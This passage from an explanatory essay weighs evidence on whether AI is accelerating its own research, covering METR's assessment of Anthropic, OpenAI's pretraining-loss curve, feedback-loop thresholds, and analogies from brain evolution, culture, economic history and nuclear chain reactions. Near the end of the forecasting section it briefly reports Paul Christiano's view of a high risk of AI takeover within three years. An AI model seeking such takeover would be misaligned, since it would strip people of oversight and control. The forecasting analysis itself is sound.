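However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If all the benefit had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they think the value of a point is probably increasing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

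The threshold could also be wrong. Among the estimates of algorithmic progress they list, one puts efficiency growth at 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scales, and another puts it at tenfold a year when all types of improvement are counted. If research effort still triples each year, the lower estimate would raise the threshold to about 18%, while the higher one would lower it to about 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9%. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than as evidence that the loop is below the threshold.

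### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Even a self-sustaining loop might not improve AI at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI optimize AI from the broad capabilities that are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. In a *narrow acceleration*, AI keeps getting better at making training cheaper, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, but improves slowly at running a company or treating patients. This could happen because a computer can quickly check whether a change reduces training cost, while good data on most other work are scarce.

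In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) similarly argues that automating AI research isn't enough to produce general superintelligence. But the ability to do AI research may not stay separate from more general abilities. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to improve a benchmark score, discovers how to make AI learn efficiently from new experience. That discovery would help with almost any kind of work.

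The loop could also run strongly for a while and then stall, a pattern called a *growth spurt*. This could happen if training a model involves two steps, each costing $50 million, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to $50.5 million, and no further progress on that step can bring the total below $50 million. A spurt can also end because a method reaches its limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

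An experiment by METR suggests that AI agents run out of easy improvements sooner than people do. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and people kept finding improvements for longer. Cunningham and colleagues compare an agent to an apple picker who quickly collects everything within reach. A more capable agent could reach higher, so the experiment shows the limits of running one model for longer but is weaker evidence of what its successors could do.

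Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a similar slowdown across the whole research process. It argues that although AI is getting much better at the narrow tasks involved in building a model, those improvements will become harder to combine as advanced systems grow more complex.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) gives one of the most detailed skeptical arguments. He expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology, but he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself.

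This gap is much larger than the one between 9% and 15%, even though Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Different levels of trust in the fourfold productivity gain could explain much of it. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that were the gain over the same 16 ECI points, the loop would need to be about four to seven times as strong, which is close to Naam's range. Both surveys rely on people's impressions of their own work, so the size of the gain remains uncertain.

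One of Naam's main arguments, as summarized by the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, is that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. That was a fair description in September 2026, but the pieces are getting longer and AI is completing more of them. OpenAI's success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. The argument is stronger if the work that remains unautomated requires the kind of judgment Narayanan describes, since AI may not learn it from practice on longer tasks.

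Naam also argues that diminishing returns make each gain in capability less useful than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Smith reports some support for this from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. As with Moore's law, however, rising costs don't by themselves show that a feedback loop would slow down.

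His remaining argument, that there was no sign of acceleration, has held up less well. Several measurements published since September show faster progress, although the causes of the speedup are disputed.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose reply Smith quotes, thinks AI research will follow the same course as mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. He argues that in both fields AI can practice thousands of times on problems whose answers a computer can check, and can persistently combine ideas from many areas. The comparison works well for making existing code run faster, where a test takes minutes, but less well for a new model design whose benefits appear only at full scale, because each attempt may take months and cost many millions of dollars. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also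 says that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, though he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. A hospital, for instance, may need years to reorganize its work around a system that a laboratory built in months. This view is compatible with an explosion in capability inside an AI company, since slow adoption wouldn't prevent the company from using its newest model for its own research. Slow adoption could, however, weaken the loop in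 which companies use revenue from better AI to buy more chips.

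## How to find the cause of an observed acceleration

Two sets of figures from November 2026 suggest that AI may be speeding up research at the companies that develop it. One shows Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, and the other shows the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models falling about seven times as fast. By the interventionist test, AI caused these accelerations only if progress would have been slower without it. Neither company ran a second research department without AI for comparison, so researchers have to work out what pattern each possible cause would produce and check for it in the data that companies release.

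### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on wide access to the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied figures on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free access to its models.

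METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers random variation in the scores but not the choices METR made in analyzing them. Other choices gave speed-ups from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

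Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own public statements had been more cautious. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the report's private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher.

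### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, previously its largest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) allows that scores might have jumped once with Mythos and otherwise risen at the old rate, if only the public models are counted. Mowshowitz thinks this explanation fails when the unreleased models in METR's data are included.

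A jump combined with a smaller change in slope might still explain the acceleration. In the LessWrong forum thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterward was 1.63 times the earlier one. This fit matched the data quite well.

An invented example shows why the three patterns are hard to tell apart. The table gives the number of points above the old trend of 15 points a year.

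| Months since the change began | Jump of 8 points in month 6 | Slope doubles at the start | Jump of 4 points in month 6, then 1.6 times the old slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 15 | 8.5 |
| 24 | 8 | 30 | 17.5 |

At six months, the single jump and the doubled slope look almost the same. At twelve months, the single jump nearly matches the mixed pattern. Telling all three apart requires a longer record, and noise in real scores makes this harder.

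Different causes should produce different shapes of acceleration. Building a larger model raises scores once, while faster research raises the slope after a delay, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and then to train its successor. dprkay argues that if the slope changed as soon as Mythos appeared, an earlier model such as Claude Opus 4.5 must have started the acceleration. Letting the slope change ten weeks after the first version of Mythos gave a ratio of 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double.

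Even a steeper slope can be a delayed effect of a jump. In dprkay's fit, recent scores excluding Mythos rise by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 along the Mythos line. The two rates can't both continue for long, or the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are catching up partly through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. One large model could then raise the scores of several later ones without research speeding up. This is only a partial explanation, since Claude Opus 5.5 and one unreleased model already score close to the Mythos line.

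The best test would be a series of models of the same size, trained without help from a larger model, with the compute for each made public. If their scores kept rising at the new rate for another year, a single jump couldn't explain the acceleration.

### Whether AI caused Anthropic's speed-up

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. dprkay notes that this might not rule out one unusually large model.

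The timing fits METR's division between an early and a later period. The share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose mostly after March 2026, well after the speed-up began. AI could have helped earlier in less independent ways, such as by writing code that engineers then checked. But some of Anthropic's researchers favor other explanations. Of the eleven whom METR quotes, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third preferred a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

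Reinforcement learning is another possible cause. OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that has been updated since. Their ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast around the time OpenAI introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled. Nobody attributed the 2024 speed-up to AI agents, which weren't yet good enough to cause it. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later.

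The two explanations predict different trends. If Anthropic is getting a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning, its scores should keep rising at the new rate. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, its scores should rise faster and faster, and OpenAI should have a second speed-up as its own agents improve. The speed-up from reinforcement learning should also be concentrated in the skills that developers train. Epoch AI found something like this after reasoning models arrived. Progress didn't accelerate on WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on such conditions.

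Growth in the industry's combined figures can accelerate even when no single company's growth does, so these figures are a poor guide to the cause. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so growth in the total moved toward tenfold as Anthropic's share increased.

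### Whether the effect is large enough

A proposed cause also has to be strong enough to produce the effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers in order to double the pace of progress. Her reasoning starts from

growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth from better software

If compute growth and software progress contributed equally before, and compute growth hasn't changed, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Software progress depends on both labor and compute for experiments. If these are equally important, tripling software progress with the same compute requires labor to become 3² = 9 times as productive. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises her estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

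The same model, without that last adjustment, shows what each available estimate of AI's help would explain.

| Estimate | Researchers' productivity | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, upper end | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Survey of Anthropic's engineers | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Needed for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up | 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
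| Needed for a full doubling | 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff | 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

The productivity gains in the two surveys would therefore explain only part of a 1.9-fold speed-up, while those in the informal reports would explain all of it. We can't use Cotra's tenfold figure to decide between them, because she derives it by assuming that AI caused the doubling. The informal reports don't rely on that assumption, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

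Output figures have a similar problem. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must still have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the analysis.

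### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's figures concern pretraining alone, so reinforcement learning can't explain them directly. On November 22, Pachocki published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

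Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times. Nine months at the new rate put OpenAI between four and five years ahead of its old trend, about half the lead that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

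The ratio is large partly because the old rate was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 about three and a half years later, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year, only about twice the rate METR uses as its baseline. The acceleration therefore looks much smaller if the flat years are treated as a temporary stall than if they are treated as normal.

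### Four explanations of the break

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that a release of stored-up human research should be the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated ideas and then used a compute overhang to train larger models. Five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, and the largest training runs take an estimated three or four, so there was time for at least one further scale-up.

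Each explanation makes its own predictions.

| Explanation | When loss should start to fall faster | What should happen next | What else should be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven research | Some months after AI agents become useful | The fall continues or gets faster as agents improve | Similar changes at other companies with good agents |
| More compute | With the first much larger training run | The fall slows when compute growth slows | Losses that match the old method's scaling law |
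| Stored-up human research | With the first successful run after the stall | The fall slows once OpenAI has used up the old ideas | Little change at companies that never stalled |
| Choice of test data | When training data or tokens change | No consistent pattern | A weak break or none on other text |

The timing counts against AI as the main cause of the original break. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents failed at more than three-quarters of the two-to-four-hour research tasks the company gave them. A model released around then would have spent several months in training, so its developers must have chosen most of its methods in 2025, presumably with weaker agents. The agents' success rate had doubled by October, so AI could have contributed much more to the later part of the decline, and to models OpenAI hasn't released yet. The task figures show that the mechanism exists, but they don't measure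 how much any completed task reduced the loss.

Compute must have played some part if OpenAI trained larger models. But steady growth in compute wouldn't be enough to make the loss fall faster, because returns under a scaling law diminish. That would take faster growth in compute, better methods, or both. Someone with OpenAI's records could compare each new model's loss with the loss that the old method's scaling law predicts for the same compute. Any fall below that prediction would have to come from better methods or data, though the comparison wouldn't show whether people or AI had found them.

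Problems with the test data are harder to assess from outside. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new system divided the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01 without the model getting any worse, because the same total error would be spread over fewer tokens. Such a change could have hidden real progress before 2026 and made the later fall look more exceptional. It wouldn't create a break in February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. Ord worries that the curve's shape may result from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data.

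The test set might also favor recent models if their training data contained more code like OpenAI's own. Measuring loss on several types of text, per character instead of per token, would address both problems.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, allows a partial comparison. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI was partly catching up. A backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic also sped up, but growing compute or AI assistance at both companies could. The companies used different test data, so the sizes of the two falls aren't comparable.

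### Why capability scores show no matching break

If lower loss makes a model more capable, OpenAI's capability scores should also have started to rise faster in early 2026. But according to Techkoll, a METR research note of December 5 found no break at that time in either ECI or METR's own index, MCI. METR developed MCI partly because models are getting harder to measure, a problem mentioned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

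METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this skill, because it only measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. Until late 2025, OpenAI's models may have improved mostly through better reasoning while their pretraining loss stayed flat. In 2026, more of the improvement may have come from pretraining. If so, capability could have risen at a fairly steady rate throughout, even though the contribution from pretraining changed abruptly.

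OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise writes that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss.

This also happens outside those two companies. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters are public. Among models with equal pretraining loss, ECI scores rose over time at 52% of the rate for the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. This is some reason to think that OpenAI's choice of code doesn't fully explain its curve, though closed models may differ.

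A sevenfold acceleration in loss is therefore good evidence that pretraining hadn't reached a limit, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) concludes. It is no evidence that capability accelerated sevenfold.

### Which causes the data can separate

The public evidence is enough to reject some simple explanations. A single jump with Mythos doesn't fit the data on Anthropic's unreleased models. AI agents are unlikely to have started the fall in OpenAI's loss, because they were still too weak when the company was designing the models involved. A backlog at OpenAI can't have caused the speed-up at Anthropic.

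An acceleration in scores isn't enough to separate the effect of AI assistance from that of other improvements people made in the same months. Better reinforcement learning, new pretraining methods and the work of new staff would all raise the same scores. These causes also interact, since a researcher with a good coding agent may finish an old idea that would otherwise have waited another year. METR's claim about training compute might separate the effect of compute from the others, but the main evidence for the claim isn't public.

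Companies could learn much more by running experiments. They could restrict some research teams to an older model, and they could train the missing combinations of methods and compute, such as old methods with new amounts of compute. Even without these experiments, a published list of each model's training compute would let outsiders test several of the explanations above.

### How forecasters responded

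Many forecasters updated their views without waiting for such tests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

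The doubling doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a gain in research productivity of about 15% per ECI point. At dprkay's rate, Anthropic gained about 29 points in the past year. Even if AI assistance went from no benefit to Cotra's tenfold benefit over that span, the gain would be about 8% per point, assuming the two indexes use the same scale. That is below 15%, but different estimates of algorithmic progress allow a threshold anywhere from 7% to 18%.

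The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. Previously, even the person with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Paul Christiano said the same month that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, but his argument was mainly about how training rewards models, not about these measurements.

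The AI Futures Project based its revision mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. If delayed gains from reinforcement learning turn out to explain most of Anthropic's acceleration, much of the reason for the revision disappears.

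## What historical analogies show about sudden jumps

Anthropic's models have been improving at the faster pace for only about a year, which is too short to show whether the acceleration will compound. People therefore also argue from history, comparing AI to the evolution of human intelligence, the growth of the world economy, the first nuclear reactor, earlier inventions, and a program that taught itself to play Go. These comparisons are useful only if whatever caused the original change also operates in AI, because two curves can have the same shape and unrelated causes.

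### Bigger brains

People who expect a sudden jump often cite human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor several million years ago, but only humans have landed on the Moon. If a fairly small change to an ape's brain made that difference, a fairly small change to an AI system might cause a similar jump in ability.

Yudkowsky (2013) makes a more careful argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, based on the pace of improvement. He sees no sign in the fossil record that better brains became steadily harder to produce. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.

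Yudkowsky finds further evidence in the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with only 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, or if extra neurons added little thinking, natural selection would favor saving the energy, and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead. The human brain is now four times the size of a chimpanzee's by his figure, or about three times according to *Emerging brain organoids*. Better brain design must therefore have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, though Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is very weak evidence of how large the returns were.

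To get from there to an explosion, Yudkowsky replaces natural selection, which improved brains from outside, with minds that improve themselves. In the earlier growth equation, if steady effort produced steady gains, and effort now rises in proportion to the level reached, growth is exponential (p equals 1). It is faster than exponential only if steady effort had been producing larger and larger gains. Nobody can tell from fossils which of these happened, because there is no scale for measuring the intelligence of *Homo erectus*. He also thinks selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, in which case progress could have stayed steady even as it became harder.

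Researchers disagree about whether brain size or brain design mattered more to the evolution of human intelligence. Yudkowsky favors design. He argues that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved much faster.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel gives more weight to brain size. Her laboratory dissolves brain tissue into a uniform "soup", stains the cell nuclei and counts them in samples under a microscope. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells, and another marker identifies the neurons. Her 2009 paper *The Human Brain in Numbers* compares the human brain with hypothetical rodent and primate brains of the same weight.

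| | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg | Primate brain of 1.5 kg | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |

In rodents, neurons get larger as the brain gains more of them, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy, compared with only 11 times in primates. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a 35-kilogram brain, almost four times as heavy as a blue whale's brain. The human brain has roughly the number of neurons expected for a primate brain of its size. The cortex, the outer layer responsible for much of our reasoning and language, even has fewer neurons than expected.

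Elephants' brains are about three times as large as ours. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, Herculano-Houzel adds that the elephant's cortex is twice the size of ours but has only a third as many neurons. She suggests that the number of neurons in the cortex is what limits a species' cognitive abilities.

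These counts are rough. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the 86 billion figure comes from four male brains, a sample compatible with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Another laboratory used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and counted 62 to 72 billion. Even the lowest count is much closer to the primate figure in the table than to the rodent one.

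But a count of neurons doesn't show how they are connected. Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas*, used brain scans to compare 18 bundles of nerve fibers in humans, chimpanzees and macaque monkeys. Some human brain areas involved in language and social thinking had connection patterns with no close match in the other species. Evolution therefore rewired the brain as well as enlarging it. One of these changes seems to have come in stages. The arcuate fascicle probably spread within the frontal lobe in apes first, and into the middle of the temporal lobe only in the human line.

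Herculano-Houzel offers another explanation for why large brains took so long to evolve. Neurons use a lot of energy, and she thinks our ancestors couldn't eat enough to support so many of them until they learned to cook. If so, the delay isn't evidence that human intelligence came mostly from better brain design.

Adding parameters to a network of the same design is the AI counterpart to growth in brain size. People have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas probably have about three times as many as baboons. Herculano-Houzel speculates that ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons, perhaps with a threshold, so that the tripling from gorillas to people would matter far more than the one from baboons to gorillas. But the GPT-3 models in the arithmetic experiment described earlier covered almost six triplings in size, and their answers improved smoothly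 when graded with partial credit. Brain evolution is some evidence that scale can be enough for large gains, but the smooth scaling laws are more direct evidence about whether gains in AI will be sudden.

### Accumulated culture

The gap between people and chimpanzees may owe less to individual brains than it seems. Engineers who design rockets, for example, rely on knowledge that people have collected over thousands of years. Yudkowsky recalls in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that when he and Hanson argued about chimpanzees, Hanson regarded the human advantage as a one-time gain from the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture. If Hanson is right, a still better brain wouldn't bring another gain of the same size.

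Yudkowsky grants that our ancestors may have crossed this kind of threshold, but he doubts that people are far beyond it. People pass on skills slowly and incompletely, while AI systems could copy them exactly. If speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit, the large gains from the printing press would be hard to explain.

The disagreement is partly about how the benefit grows with the share of knowledge that each generation passes on. Suppose that every generation learns one unit of knowledge for itself and passes on a share f of everything it knows. Total knowledge then levels off at

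1 / (1 − f)

In this model, if each generation passes on half of what it knows, people end up knowing twice as much as they would if nothing were passed on. Passing on 90% multiplies their knowledge by ten, and passing on 99% multiplies it by a hundred. A species that passes on half therefore still has most of the gain ahead of it. But if the benefit comes mainly from a few crucial skills, such as making fire, passing on the first 1% of knowledge could help more than passing on all the rest.

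Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that culture explains why human progress was so sudden, and that AI development has no equivalent. In other animals, what an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. On this account, brains had been improving gradually, and progress sped up when culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost.

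AI developers put most of the compute for a model into one large training run instead of training millions of tiny models and deleting them, so they don't waste learning on that scale. Each new model starts from random parameters, but it also uses far more compute than the last. If every model uses ten times as much compute as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would add little.

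But Pope's account of evolution is too simple. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers, so some learning passed between generations long before humans existed. This makes it less clear what changed with humans. If one invention, such as language, made the difference, AI might have a similar invention ahead of it. AI may also have a closer parallel to learning that dies with the individual, since what an agent works out during a task is lost when the task ends unless its developer trains it back into the model or stores it for later use. A good way to combine what millions of agents learn could bring a large gain, though again developers would probably notice that this learning was being lost and try to keep more of it.

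*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to excluding evolution from forecasts once we understand why it sped up, since that standard would rule out most comparisons with the past. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen, either because AI contributes to AI research or because AI systems deliberately seek out new training data that teach them useful skills. He expects either to bring a smaller relative jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

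### What natural selection was selecting for

Christiano gives another reason why the human case looks abrupt, in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that natural selection wasn't mainly favoring chimpanzees that could make technology, do science or accumulate culture. The abilities that give people their huge advantage have little to do with what a chimpanzee needs, so comparing the two species by their technology exaggerates the difference in general ability. The gap would be much smaller if they were compared on finding food in a forest.

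AI companies, in contrast, continually select for useful abilities. An AI system halfway to human ability would be more useful in an office than a chimpanzee, because its developers would have trained it for office work. If Christiano is right, we should therefore see a series of increasingly useful systems, without a sudden jump at the end. Programming fits this prediction well so far, since AI that completed lines of code came before agents that finish whole research tasks.

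The argument depends on developers not overlooking simple, powerful improvements for long. According to a comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, simple changes likely made our ancestors much better at culture, and the real issue is whether AI developers would miss changes like these. Developers sometimes do miss them for a while, as Anthropic may have done with large-scale reinforcement learning. But that technique seems to have doubled the rate of progress, which is a tiny change compared with the one culture brought, and OpenAI's competitors were able to copy the idea.

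### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson compares AI to the history of the world economy, which he divides into long periods of roughly exponential growth, or *growth modes*. In round numbers, his estimates are:

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 67 times |

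If the next mode were 67 to 250 times as fast as industry, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson has used several versions of this estimate, and Yudkowsky cites one from 1998 that gives a doubling time of between a month and a year. (Today's economy grows more slowly than the table implies.)

Each transition had a different mechanism. Farmers could produce more food from the same land, so populations grew and more people could invent things. Industry added machines, cheap energy and organized science. AI has a plausible counterpart to population growth, because companies can make AI workers much faster than people can raise children. In another 1998 paper, Hanson modeled a similar economy, in which computers running copies of human minds could replace skilled workers. He found that output would double within months. To see why, suppose an AI worker earns enough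 in three months to pay for its own hardware and electricity. An owner who reinvested the earnings could double the number of AI workers every three months, as long as chip production and customer demand grew as fast.

This would be explosive growth by any ordinary standard, but Hanson doesn't expect a sudden jump by one project. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought AI would develop as gradually as farming and industry did, with each invention giving many people a starting point for the next. Even a gradual transition could be fast, though. The Industrial Revolution took many decades, only a fraction of the thousand years the farming economy needed to double. If the next transition also took only a fraction of the industrial economy's doubling time, it would be over within a few years.

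Three modes give only two speed-ups to extrapolate from, or three if the origin of humans counts as another transition, and these transitions had different causes. The early data are also weak, because nobody recorded the output of the foraging economy. Researchers estimate it from uncertain population figures and an assumed income close to subsistence. If output in that period had doubled every 100,000 years instead of every 250,000, the first speed-up would have been 100 times instead of 250. The fastest forecast would then be a doubling every eight weeks instead of every three.

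Yudkowsky thinks nobody can know enough to forecast the next doubling time as precisely as Hanson does. He also argues that farmers, scientists and engineers reinvested their gains in better tools but could never use them to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, while AI systems could do the equivalent. This difference is a good reason to expect the past to be a poor guide, but we can't use it to work out how much faster AI would be. That depends on the returns to research, which we can't measure from economic history before AI.

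### The first nuclear reactor

In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons that can split other nuclei. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A pile of uranium always contains a few neutrons, because some nuclei split by themselves. If these supply S new neutrons in each generation, and k is below 1, the total levels off at

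S / (1 − k)

This is the same formula as in the model of culture, with k in place of the share of knowledge passed on.

| k | Where the number of neutrons levels off |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 × S |
| 0.99 | 100 × S |
| 0.999 | 1,000 × S |
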